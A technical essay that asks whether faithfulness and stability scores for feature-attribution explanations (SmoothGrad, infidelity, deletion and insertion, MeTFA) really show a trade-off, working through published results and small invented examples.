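# Do faithfulness scores support a trade-off between stable and faithful attribution explanations?

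## What stability and faithfulness scores measure

An attribution is a list of numbers that explains one output of a machine-learning model. Each number gives the importance of one input feature (a pixel in an image, a word in a sentence, a column in a table) to that output. Engineers use attributions to find out what a model relies on. For example, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes a photograph of sheep in which an image classifier also detected a cow. The attribution map placed the evidence for the cow on a black sheep.

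Users want an attribution to be stable, meaning that it changes little when the input changes slightly, and faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model does. Many papers hold that these aims conflict. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) lists the pair among the trade-offs that earlier work had shown. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of definitions, calls it only a "potential tension" and cites work on both sides. The survey also found the terminology inconsistent, with one paper using "robustness" for what another calls "stability" or even "fidelity".

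### Attributions on a model with four columns

Suppose a lender's model scores a loan application as four times income, plus savings, plus twice the years in the current job, plus three times the number of guarantors. The units and numbers are invented. One applicant has an income of 1, savings of 10, three years in the job and no guarantor, so the score is 4 + 10 + 6 + 0 = 20.

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input |
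|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Savings | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Years in job | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Guarantors | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The gradient measures how much the score would change per unit of change in each feature. It ranks income first and guarantors second, although this applicant has no guarantor. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, which splits the score of 20 into the amounts that the features contributed. It ranks savings first and guarantors last.

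Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference for images. A gradient shows which changes would make a picture more or less car-like, not which parts of the picture are evidence for a car. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives zero attribution to any pixel whose value is zero. If black is encoded as zero, a black ball on a white background therefore gets no attribution, however much the classifier depends on it.

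In the lender's model the gradient is the same for every applicant. In a deep network it differs from one input to the next, often violently. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image along a line so short that a person could not tell its two ends apart, and the slopes for a single pixel swung widely on the way. Their remedy was smoothing, which means averaging the attributions of many nearby inputs. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input $n$ times, computes the gradient map $M_c$ for class $c$ each time, and takes the mean:

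$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ determines how far around the input the averaging extends. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues chose noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond 50 samples.

The ReLU, a standard building block of image networks, shows the effect of averaging in one dimension. It outputs zero for negative inputs and copies positive ones, so its gradient is 0 at −0.01 and 1 at 0.01. Averaged over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two gradients become 0.46 and 0.54, which is far more stable. Whether the smoothed gradient is less faithful depends on the size of the input change. For a tiny step around 0.01, the raw gradient is exactly right and the smoothed one is off by nearly half. If the input instead drops by 0.5, the smoothed gradient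 is more accurate. It implies that the output falls by 0.27 and the raw gradient implies a fall of 0.5, while the actual fall is only 0.01.

### Max-sensitivity

The usual stability number is max-sensitivity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) defined in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*. For an attribution method $\Phi$, a model $f$, an input $x$ and a radius $r$, it is the largest change in the attribution over all inputs within distance $r$:

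$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{MAX}}(\Phi, f, x, r) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

A lower max-sensitivity means a more stable explanation. In practice, an evaluator samples random neighbours of $x$ and keeps the largest change found, which can understate the true maximum but never overstate it. For the lender's model, the gradient has a max-sensitivity of zero. Gradient times input has a max-sensitivity of 0.4 with a radius of 0.1, because raising income by 0.1 raises income's contribution by 0.4, and no other move of that length changes the explanation more.

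An attribution that gives every feature a score of 1, for any applicant and any model, has zero sensitivity and is therefore perfectly stable, but it carries no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure and conclude that one should lower sensitivity only while monitoring faithfulness. The example doesn't show that every gain in stability loses information, although it makes the trade-off claim intuitive. Making a jittery gradient slightly more stable might remove only the jitter.

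A good attribution may be somewhat unstable. Subhash and colleagues distinguish the model's sensitivity from the explanation's, and note that a faithful explanation of a highly sensitive model may have to be sensitive too. They also warn that max-sensitivity is hard to compare across methods whose scores have different ranges. Halving every number in an attribution halves its max-sensitivity without changing the ranking of the features, so comparisons need a common scale.

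### Deletion and insertion

Most faithfulness scores measure how a model's output changes when its input is altered. They derive from a procedure by Samek and colleagues, who ordered small squares of an image by attribution, "most relevant first", and overwrote them one after another with random pixel values. They recorded how fast the classifier's score for the class fell and compared this with the result for a random ordering of the squares. A steep fall meant that the attribution had identified regions the classifier relied on.

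Petsiuk and colleagues gave the procedure its now standard form, the deletion score. An evaluator computes it as follows:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a baseline, a stand-in value such as zero, the average, a blur or noise.
3. Query the model on the altered input and note the output.
4. Replace the next feature as well, query again, and go on until none of the original input remains.
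5. Plot the output against the fraction of features removed and take the area under the curve.

A lower area counts as more faithful. With a baseline of zero, the two attributions of the loan application give these curves:

| Features removed | Order by gradient times input | Score | Order by gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 20 | | 20 |
| 1 | savings | 10 | income | 16 |
| 2 | years in job | 4 | guarantors | 16 |
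| 3 | income | 0 | years in job | 10 |
| 4 | guarantors | 0 | savings | 0 |

Dividing the scores by 20 and joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.30 for gradient times input and 0.65 for the gradient. By the deletion score, gradient times input is much more faithful, even though the gradient gives this model's slopes exactly. This result comes from the baseline, because setting a feature to zero removes exactly the amount that gradient times input assigns to it. If the lender had replaced savings with a typical value of 9, the score would have fallen by one point instead of ten, and savings would no longer belong at the top of the list.

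To compute the insertion score, the evaluator starts from an input made entirely of baseline values, restores the features in order of rank, and takes the area under the rising curve. A larger area counts as more faithful. For gradient times input, the curve takes the values 0, 10, 16, 20, 20, and the area is 0.70. Removing features from the original input in the reverse order, least relevant first, gives 20, 20, 16, 10, 0 and the same area. The two areas always match when the baseline is the same, because insertion visits the same inputs as least-relevant-first deletion, in the opposite direction.

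In published work the baselines often differ, and choosing them is a matter of judgment. Petsiuk and colleagues set removed pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They insert pixels into a blurred image, because the classifier may mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon.

Scoring conventions also vary between papers. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, define faithfulness as insertion minus deletion, which comes to 0.40 for the gradient times input scores above. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies the scores to the words of a text and treats a higher deletion score as better, because its deletion curve tracks how often the model's answer flips.

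### Infidelity and retraining

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the features and throw the sizes of the scores away. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced alongside max-sensitivity, uses the sizes. It treats an attribution as a forecast. Subtract some random perturbation $I$ from the input, use the attribution to predict the resulting fall in the output, and compare the prediction with the real fall:

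$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{T}\Phi(f,x) - (f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I^{T}\Phi$ multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's score and sums the products. The infidelity is the expected squared error, and a lower value means a more faithful explanation. Suppose the perturbation sets one of the applicant's four features to zero, each with equal probability. The gradient then predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The constant attribution of all ones correctly predicts the change for savings (10) and guarantors (0), but it predicts a fall of 1 for income, where the actual fall is 4, and a fall of 3 for years in the job, where the actual fall is 6. Its squared errors are 0, 0, 9 and 9, so its infidelity is their mean, 4.5.

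Gradient times input does not fit the unadjusted infidelity formula because its scores already contain the feature values. Yeh and colleagues use an adjusted version for such attributions and advise against comparing the two kinds of attribution with each other. On the loan application, the adjusted version would also give gradient times input a perfect 0, so deletion gives different scores to two attributions that infidelity, adjusted where needed, scores equally.

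Infidelity depends on the choice of perturbation, much as deletion depends on the choice of baseline. The perturbation may set a group of features to zero, move the whole input to a noisy reference point, or blank out a random square of an image. Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods each achieve the lowest possible infidelity under some perturbation. The gradient is optimal when the perturbation changes one feature by a vanishingly small amount. When the perturbation sets one feature to zero, the optimal attribution is equivalent to occlusion, a method that blanks each feature in turn and records the drop in the model's output. An infidelity score is therefore not fully defined unless the perturbation is reported with it.

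A retraining test removes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model on what is left and measures the drop in accuracy. ROAR, by Sara Hooker and colleagues, is the first well-known test of this kind. It was designed to avoid testing a model on inputs with features removed when the model was not trained on such inputs.

### Why nobody can check the scores directly

Researchers can measure the error of a model's prediction by comparing it with the correct answer, but they cannot do the same for an attribution because nobody has the true explanation for a neural network. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. Without true explanations, researchers also cannot establish that a faithfulness score is valid, meaning that it measures what it should. They can establish only whether it is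 reliable, meaning that it gives similar results under similar conditions.

Artificial data sets are of limited help. A researcher can build images in which only one object determines the label, but the trained model may rely on something else, in which case the known answer describes the data rather than the model. In one demonstration by Hedström and colleagues, on a classifier of handwritten digits, the plain gradient ranked first among three methods by one faithfulness score and last by another, and there was no independent way to tell which score was right.

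The loan model only partly avoids this difficulty. Its formula is fully known, but we still have to decide whether "important" means slope or contribution. Tadesse and colleagues settle this by defining faithfulness as closeness to the gradient. Under that definition, the raw gradient is perfectly faithful to every model, and any change from smoothing makes it less faithful.

Removing features can also create an out-of-distribution input, which is one unlike the training data, such as a photograph with half its pixels greyed out. The model's output may then reflect how unusual the input is rather than which features are missing. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers on images consisting only of a baseline. For most of the baselines tested, the classifier confidently predicted one class, although an image with no content should have produced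 a nearly even spread across the classes.

Picard and colleagues measure how far an input lies from the training data by its distance to the nearest training example in the model's internal representation. Even unaltered photographs can lie far enough away to affect how well an attribution method scores. Samek and colleagues tested gradient maps for a scene classifier on images from the same collection as its training data and on images from a different one. The maps beat a random ordering on images from the same collection, at least in the early steps, but did worse than random on the others. Their explanation was that a network's gradients are poorly trained in regions where it has seen little data.

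### The form of a trade-off claim

A trade-off claim compares the stability and faithfulness scores of at least two attributions of the same model. In an invented example, the raw gradient has a max-sensitivity of 0.9 and a deletion score of 0.12, while its smoothed version has 0.3 and 0.15. The smoothed map is more stable but does worse on deletion. Someone claiming a trade-off would infer that the gain in stability reduced faithfulness.

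The inference to a trade-off may be wrong even if the four numbers are correct. A pattern among a few existing methods shows only how those methods behave. Showing that no attribution could do well on both stability and faithfulness would take a proof, which needs a fixed definition of faithfulness.

Even the modest version can fail in three ways. One is that the faithfulness score may measure something other than faithfulness. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps score better on deletion, while more spread-out maps score better on insertion, which starts from an all-black image unlike any real one. Averaging can change how sharp a map is, so a change in either score after smoothing may reflect the map's new sharpness more than its accuracy.

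The result may also depend on the baseline, the perturbation, the amount of smoothing, or the version of the score. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) proposes a method for stabilising maps. It reports slightly lower faithfulness for some of these maps on the traditional scores but clearly higher faithfulness on new "robust" scores, so either set of scores alone would lead to the opposite conclusion from the other.

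The difference may also be noise, since the scores are averages over a sample of inputs and often over random perturbations too. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Kasmi and colleagues found a faithfulness of 0.010 for SmoothGrad and 0.008 for the unsmoothed gradient map, but their table gives no margins of error. A gap of 0.002 is too small to support a general rule. On the score's two components, SmoothGrad was better on deletion (0.119 against 0.140) but worse on insertion (0.129 against 0.148).

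## Smoothing judged by infidelity: two opposite conclusions

Yeh and colleagues used two scores, infidelity and max-sensitivity, to argue that smoothing can make an attribution both more stable and more faithful. Four years later, in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) reported a proof that the same smoothing method, SmoothGrad, trades stability against faithfulness. The two conclusions can both hold, because the effect of smoothing depends on the size of the input change whose effect the attribution is supposed to predict.

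### Why smoothing could reduce infidelity

Yeh and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, $a$ and $b$. The plane is divided into narrow strips that alternate between output rising only with $a$ and output rising only with $b$. At $a = 20$ and $b = 11.9$, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so $b$ looks irrelevant. When $b$ increases to 12.1, the gradient flips to (0, 1). At $b = 15.9$ the output reaches 18, a gain of 2, though the first gradient predicts no change. The average gradient over a large area is close to (0.5, 0.5), which predicts the gain correctly and barely changes from one point to the next. But when $b$ increases only from 11.9 to 11.95, the output stays at 16, so the raw gradient is the accurate one.

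The formula for the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity leads to the same idea. For random perturbations $I$, Yeh and colleagues prove that it is

$$\Phi^*(f,x) = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^T]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I I^T\, \mathrm{IG}(f,x,I)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{IG}$ is the average gradient along the straight line from $x-I$ to $x$. The best attribution is thus a weighted average of gradients over the region that the perturbations cover. If that region is large compared with the jitter in the gradient, averaging should bring a raw gradient closer to the optimum.

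They also prove that an attribution far more unstable than its model cannot have low infidelity throughout a neighbourhood, which rules out one kind of trade-off between stability and faithfulness. If small changes to the input change the attribution's predictions much more than they change the model's output, the predictions cannot match the output everywhere nearby, so the attribution must predict badly at some point.

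### The two smoothing theorems

Both theorems concern a smoothed attribution $\Phi_k$, which averages an attribution $\Phi$ over points $z$ near $x$ with weights $k(x,z)$. With Gaussian weights and the gradient as $\Phi$, this is SmoothGrad. The first theorem is about stability:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{MAX}}(\Phi_k,f,x,r) \le \int \mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{MAX}}(\Phi,f,z,r)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

The smoothed attribution is no more sensitive than the original is on average in the neighbourhood, but smoothing can still increase sensitivity at individual inputs. For example, the raw gradient of the ReLU is 0 everywhere within a radius of 0.1 of the input −0.15, so its max-sensitivity there is 0. With a smoothing width of 0.1, the smoothed gradient has a max-sensitivity of 0.24 at the same input, because smoothing spreads the jump at zero to nearby inputs.

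The second theorem is about infidelity. Write $\Delta_I f(x) = f(x) - f(x-I)$ for the actual change in the output, and draw $z$ from the smoothing weights around $x$. The theorem uses two constants:

$$C_1 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(\Delta_I f(z)-\Delta_I f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(I^T\Phi(f,z)-\Delta_I f(x))^2\big]}$$

$$C_2 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_{I}\big[(\mathbb{E}_z[I^T\Phi(f,z)]-\Delta_I f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{I,z}\big[(I^T\Phi(f,z)-\Delta_I f(x))^2\big]}$$

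The two denominators are the same: the error made by using a neighbour's attribution to predict what happens at $x$. $C_1$ is small when the model responds to perturbations in much the same way at neighbouring points while the attributions there vary a lot. $C_2$ measures how much of the error survives averaging. It equals 1 if all the neighbours err in the same direction by the same amount, and it approaches 0 if their errors cancel. The theorem then bounds the infidelity of the smoothed attribution:

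$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k,f,x) \le \frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

If the fraction in front is below 1, the smoothed attribution has lower infidelity than the original attribution's average over nearby inputs. For example, when $C_1 = 0.04$, the denominator is 0.6, so any $C_2$ below 0.6 guarantees this reduction.

The published condition on $C_1$ is wrong. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, but the divisor is zero at $C_1 = 1/4$ and negative above that. At $C_1 = 0.5$, the formula would require infidelity to be below a negative number, which is impossible because infidelity is an average of squares. The error is in a preliminary step of the proof, which divides an inequality by $1-2\sqrt{C_1}$ as if that were always positive.

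The theorem is easy to repair by applying the triangle inequality to the same quantities. This gives a divisor of $(1-\sqrt{C_1})^2$, which is valid for every $C_1$ below 1 and makes the bound slightly tighter. But when $C_1 = 0.5$, the repaired theorem guarantees a gain only if $C_2$ is below 0.086, meaning that averaging must cancel more than nine tenths of the squared error. The theorem is therefore useful mainly when the model is much steadier than its attributions.

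Whether real networks satisfy the condition is an empirical question. A conference reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues asked whether anyone could estimate $C_1$ and $C_2$ in practice. The published tables report the two scores directly, without $C_1$ or $C_2$. Another reviewer thought sensitivity and fidelity were so highly correlated that there was little value in showing that both could be improved together.

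### What the tables show

Yeh and colleagues tested three attribution methods with and without smoothing: the gradient, Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input) and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network). The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. Some tests used the plain attribution and others multiplied it by the input, as in the loan example. The perturbation replaced the whole image with a noisy blank for plain attributions and blanked out random squares for multiplied ones.

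| Test | Attribution | Max-sensitivity, raw → smoothed | Infidelity, raw → smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | Gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, plain | Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| MNIST, multiplied | Gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| MNIST, multiplied | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10, multiplied | Gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
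| CIFAR-10, multiplied | Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, multiplied | Gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, multiplied | Integrated Gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| ImageNet, multiplied | Guided backpropagation | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

To two decimals, smoothing improves both scores in ten of the twelve comparisons by Yeh and colleagues, and makes neither score worse in any of them. In the other two, the CIFAR-10 gradient is no more stable after smoothing, and guided backpropagation on ImageNet is no more faithful. Their statement that smoothing improves both scores for every attribution on every data set is therefore slightly too strong.

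Smoothing reduces infidelity by very different amounts. It cuts the infidelity of the plain MNIST gradient by 55 percent, but that of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 by less than 1 percent. On ImageNet, the infidelity of the gradient and of Integrated Gradients falls by only 0.01. Each figure is an average over 50 images, and Yeh and colleagues give no error bars, so we cannot tell the smallest reductions from noise. The ImageNet results show that stability can roughly double with no visible rise in infidelity, which counts against a general trade-off, but they are weak evidence that smoothing makes ImageNet attributions more faithful.

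An appendix table for a normally trained MNIST network adds some doubt about the size of the stability gains. In that table, smoothing lowers the max-sensitivity of the multiplied gradient from 2.32 to 1.82, a 22 percent reduction. In the main table, it falls from 0.56 to 0.28, a 50 percent reduction.

Before computing max-sensitivity, Yeh and colleagues scaled every attribution to the same length, so the gain in stability isn't just a result of smoothing shrinking the numbers. Before computing infidelity, they multiplied each attribution by whatever factor gave it the best score. This is fair to methods with different units, but it also means that a smoothed map is penalized only for errors in the relative importance of the features, not for getting the overall size of the effect wrong.

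A trade-off does appear on ImageNet, though not on MNIST, when different methods are compared with each other instead of with their smoothed versions. On ImageNet, the attribution optimised for the square-blanking perturbation has by far the lowest infidelity (0.04) but also the highest max-sensitivity (1.33), so the most faithful method is also the least stable. On MNIST, the attribution built in the same way has the lowest infidelity (0.46) and the lowest max-sensitivity (0.24) of all the multiplied maps.

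### Does the gain matter to people?

Yeh and colleagues checked infidelity against human judgment in a case where they knew roughly what the model relied on. They made images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one classifier that relied on the picture and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people looked at attributions and guessed which half the model used.

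| Attribution | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimised for infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The ordering matches the ranking by infidelity. But each person judged each attribution once per model, which makes 32 guesses per attribution, so the raw and smoothed gradients differ by only one correct answer. Both did about as well as chance, so the study cannot show that smoothing helped anyone. It does support using infidelity to spot a very good attribution, at least when the perturbation blanks exactly the halves that people must choose between.

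A second check gave a mixed result. Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of a network and measured how similar the attributions stayed, reasoning that faithful attributions should change when the model does. Smoothing lowered the correlation between the attributions before and after randomisation from 0.17 to 0.10, which is an improvement. But when they ignored the signs of the scores, which many published heat maps omit, smoothing raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.62.

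### Too much smoothing

The main experiments used a single smoothing radius, 0.2. In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 2.0 for the plain gradient on MNIST. As the radius grew, max-sensitivity fell, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. The reviewer who asked about the constants judged from this curve that the best radius was about 1, which would make the 0.2 used in the main experiments too small.

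On this curve, whether stability trades off against fidelity depends on the smoothing radius. Up to a radius of about 1, more smoothing improves both scores. Beyond that, it improves stability but reduces fidelity. An experimenter who compared radii of 0.1 and 0.5 would conclude that there is no trade-off, while one who compared 1 and 2 would find one. Yeh and colleagues claim only that a trade-off "need not exist" given the right amount of smoothing.

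### The proof of a trade-off

Tan and Tian prove that a robust model already has robust explanations, and that for other models, combining the model with a smoothing kernel gives strictly more robust explanations. They then argue that this added robustness can reduce faithfulness. They prove that the trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report that experiments with six explanation methods on four backbones (the networks being explained) confirm it. Their claim covers any model, but they say only that an explanation "may also become less faithful" as it becomes more robust. This does not contradict a proof that smoothing can increase faithfulness under certain conditions. The two papers conflict only if one reads either result as a rule for all cases.

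Smoothing can be expected to lose some faithfulness, because averaging a model's gradients over noisy copies of an input gives exactly the gradient of a different model, one whose output at each point is the average of the original's outputs nearby. SmoothGrad therefore explains this blurred model exactly, rather than the original. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, treat smoothing in general this way. They argue that methods such as Grad-CAM, which draws its map from a late layer of an image network, in effect explain a smoother surrogate and so are less faithful to the original model. They define and measure this "explanation gap".

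How much this gap matters depends on the definition of faithfulness. According to Tadesse and colleagues, Tan and Tian's faithfulness metric reduces to gradient matching if the perturbations are Gaussian and Euclidean distance serves as the measure of similarity. Gradient matching scores an attribution by its squared distance from the raw gradient:

$$\int \|\Phi(f,x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2\,dx$$

In that setting the conflict follows by construction, because the raw gradient always scores a perfect zero and more smoothing makes the score worse. One can write a gradient as a sum of waves, and Gaussian averaging shrinks every wave, by more as the width increases. The smoothed map therefore moves further from the raw one and varies less between neighbouring inputs. So for any model whose gradient isn't constant, smoothing raises stability and lowers faithfulness. For a linear model, smoothing changes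 nothing, so there is no trade-off.

This reasoning assumes exact averages over the whole input space. With finite samples the relation can be less exact, and Tadesse and colleagues found that varying SmoothGrad's smoothing parameter can change the two properties in unintuitive ways. The argument from the definition also doesn't apply to "local accuracy", a second score from Tan and Tian, which Tadesse and colleagues list among those that compare the model's output with a linear approximation built from the attribution. When experiments use gradient matching, however, finding a trade-off on six methods or on sixty adds little, because the definition already guarantees it for smoothed gradients.

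In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) define the fidelity error of a smoothed map as its expected distance from the same method's unsmoothed map, in the worst case over inputs and training sets. They explain in a footnote that "fidelity" means faithfulness to the original map. By this definition, every unsmoothed method has zero error, even a constant attribution that ignores the model. The error measures how much smoothing changed a map, but not whether the change made the map a better or worse description of the network.

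Their theory gives an upper bound on this error of $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $m$ is the number of input features and $\Lambda$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The bound grows with $\sigma$, but the error doesn't have to. For a linear network, the error stays at zero. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the error did rise consistently with $\sigma$.

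Ye and Farnia's stability also differs from max-sensitivity, because it concerns how much a map changes when the network learns from different training data. They trained two networks on separate halves of a data set and compared the maps for the same image. Smoothing raised the structural similarity of the two ImageNet gradient maps from 0.163 to 0.227 and the overlap between their 500 top-ranked pixels from 0.061 to 0.122. Across 16 comparisons, which also varied the training recipe and the architecture, the overlap always increased, while structural similarity increased in 13, stayed the same in one and fell in two. This is useful evidence that smoothed maps depend less on incidental details of training, but it has little bearing on the trade-off between max-sensitivity and faithfulness.

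### One function, two verdicts

An invented function with a single input shows how the two conclusions fit together. Let

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(20x)$$

This function is a straight line of slope 1 with small, fast ripples on top. Its gradient is $1 + 2\cos(20x)$, which is 3 at $x = 0$. Smoothing the gradient with Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ changes its value there to $1 + 2e^{-200\sigma^2}$, or 1.27 for $\sigma = 0.1$. This smoothed gradient is much more stable, with a max-sensitivity of 0.38 within a radius of 0.1 around zero, compared with 2.83 for the raw gradient.

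To compute infidelity, draw the perturbations from a Gaussian of width $t$. The formula for the optimal attribution then simplifies, in any number of dimensions, to the gradient smoothed with width $t$. Every other attribution has an excess error over this optimum of

$$t^2\,\|\Phi-\Phi^*\|^2$$

Infidelity with Gaussian perturbations is therefore also a form of gradient matching, with a smoothed gradient as the target. As $t$ approaches zero, the target becomes the raw gradient.

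| Perturbation width $t$ | Best attribution | Excess error of raw gradient (3) | Excess error of smoothed gradient (1.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2.96 | 0.0000002 | 0.0003 |

With a perturbation width of $t = 0.1$, the smoothed gradient is the best possible attribution, so smoothing improves both stability and faithfulness. With $t = 0.01$, the raw gradient is almost perfect and the smoothed gradient has more than a thousand times as much excess error, so smoothing improves stability by the same amount but reduces faithfulness. The model, the input and the two attributions are the same in both rows. Only $t$ differs, and the conclusion changes at about $t = 0.053$.

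The example also reproduces the shape of the MNIST curve. With the perturbation width fixed at 0.1, the excess error falls from 0.030 without smoothing to 0 at a smoothing width of 0.1, then rises towards 0.0007 as the smoothed gradient flattens to 1. Smoothing reduces the error until it averages over the range that the perturbations cover. Beyond that, it removes slope that still affects the function's response to the perturbations.

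It is also a counterexample to the published version of the second smoothing theorem. With both widths at 0.1, $C_1$ is about 0.55, which satisfies the stated condition, and $C_2$ is about 0.38. The published bound is then −0.80 times the average infidelity nearby, which is impossible because infidelity cannot be negative. The repaired bound is 5.6 times that average, which is correct but too loose to guarantee an improvement. Smoothing still cuts the infidelity at $x = 0$ from 0.034 to 0.004, so it can help well outside the cases the theorem covers.

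In this single-input example, the rescaling that Yeh and colleagues applied would turn both 3 and 1.27 into the optimum. With many pixels, as in the MNIST and ImageNet experiments, rescaling cannot correct the relative sizes of the scores, and the perturbation still determines which relative sizes are best. Yeh and colleagues chose large perturbations, which favour attributions that average over a wide region. They moved whole images to a noisy blank and, on ImageNet, blanked squares 10 to 30 pixels wide. Gradient matching favours whichever attribution best predicts the effect of a vanishingly small change, which few people looking at a heat map of a photograph have in mind.

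## The same maps judged by deletion and insertion: trade-offs that change sign

Smoothing can change deletion and insertion scores only by reordering the pixels. Whether the new order counts as more or less faithful depends on the score, the attribution method and whether the test image is clean or noisy. The most useful data come from MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution). *Is your explanation stable?* proposes this stabilising procedure, which works with any attribution method.

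### How MeTFA stabilises a map

MeTFA builds a stabilised map in four steps:

1. Make several copies of the image, ten by default, and add random noise to each.
2. Run the attribution method on every copy.
3. For each pixel, sort the ten scores from lowest to highest.
4. Discard the extremes and average the scores in the middle.

A confidence interval for the median determines how many scores to discard. Each score is equally likely to fall above or below the median, so the number below it behaves like the number of heads in ten coin tosses. The chance of getting at most one head is about 1 percent, and the chance of at most two is about 5 percent. A 95 percent interval allows 2.5 percent on each side, so the cut is one. The published formula then averages the second-lowest to the eighth-lowest score.

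A hypothetical pixel with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 has a plain average of 0.36 and a MeTFA score of 0.30. If the 0.9 were 0.5 instead, the plain average would drop to 0.32 and the MeTFA score would stay at 0.30.

SmoothGrad averages all the copies, including outliers, while MeTFA discards the extremes first. MeTFA's gradient maps for the image network ResNet-50 are about 5 percent less variable than SmoothGrad's with ten copies, and 10 to 11 percent less variable with 70. Most of MeTFA's stability therefore comes from ordinary averaging, so its results are relevant to smoothing in general.

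*Is your explanation stable?* measures stability by adding random noise to an image ten times, taking the standard deviation of each pixel's attribution, and averaging over pixels and over 100 images. Lower values mean more stable maps. This measures the typical change in a map, not the largest change as max-sensitivity does. The figures below average over three kinds of test noise (normal, uniform and changes in brightness), with uniform noise in MeTFA's own first step.

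| Attribution method | Network | Ordinary map | MeTFA map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | DenseNet-169 | 0.116 | 0.051 |
| IGOS | ResNet-50 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| ScoreCAM | ResNet-50 | 0.040 | 0.034 |

RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, covers the image with random masks and assigns importance to the pixels that are visible when the model's score is high. IGOS searches for a small area that accounts for the prediction. ScoreCAM combines the network's activation maps.

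Much of the large gain for RISE may come from using ten times as many masks. RISE's masks are random, so two runs on the same image give different maps. Averaging ten independent runs would cut that randomness by a factor of about 3.2 even without adding noise to the image, and the actual reduction is a factor of 2.3. A fair control would be a single run on the clean image with 10,000 masks instead of 1,000.

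ScoreCAM gains little, and it gets worse when the test noise is a change in brightness, with the variation of its maps rising from 0.011 to 0.017.

### Scores on clean images

*Is your explanation stable?* computes deletion and insertion for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on another network, VGG16, and divides both scores by the model's score for the whole image. It leaves out gradient maps on the grounds that they are not designed to highlight the features that support a prediction. Each cell below gives the ordinary map's score first and the MeTFA map's score second.

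| Attribution method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreCAM | 0.6101 → 0.5897 | 0.1439 → 0.1571 | 0.4662 → 0.4326 |
| RISE | 0.5556 → 0.5508 | 0.1550 → 0.1767 | 0.4006 → 0.3741 |
| IGOS | 0.3360 → 0.3881 | 0.1002 → 0.1107 | 0.2358 → 0.2774 |

The deletion scores alone support the trade-off claim, since all three methods get worse by 9 to 14 percent. On insertion, ScoreCAM gets slightly worse, RISE hardly changes and IGOS improves by 16 percent. The combined score falls by about 7 percent for ScoreCAM and RISE and rises by 18 percent for IGOS.

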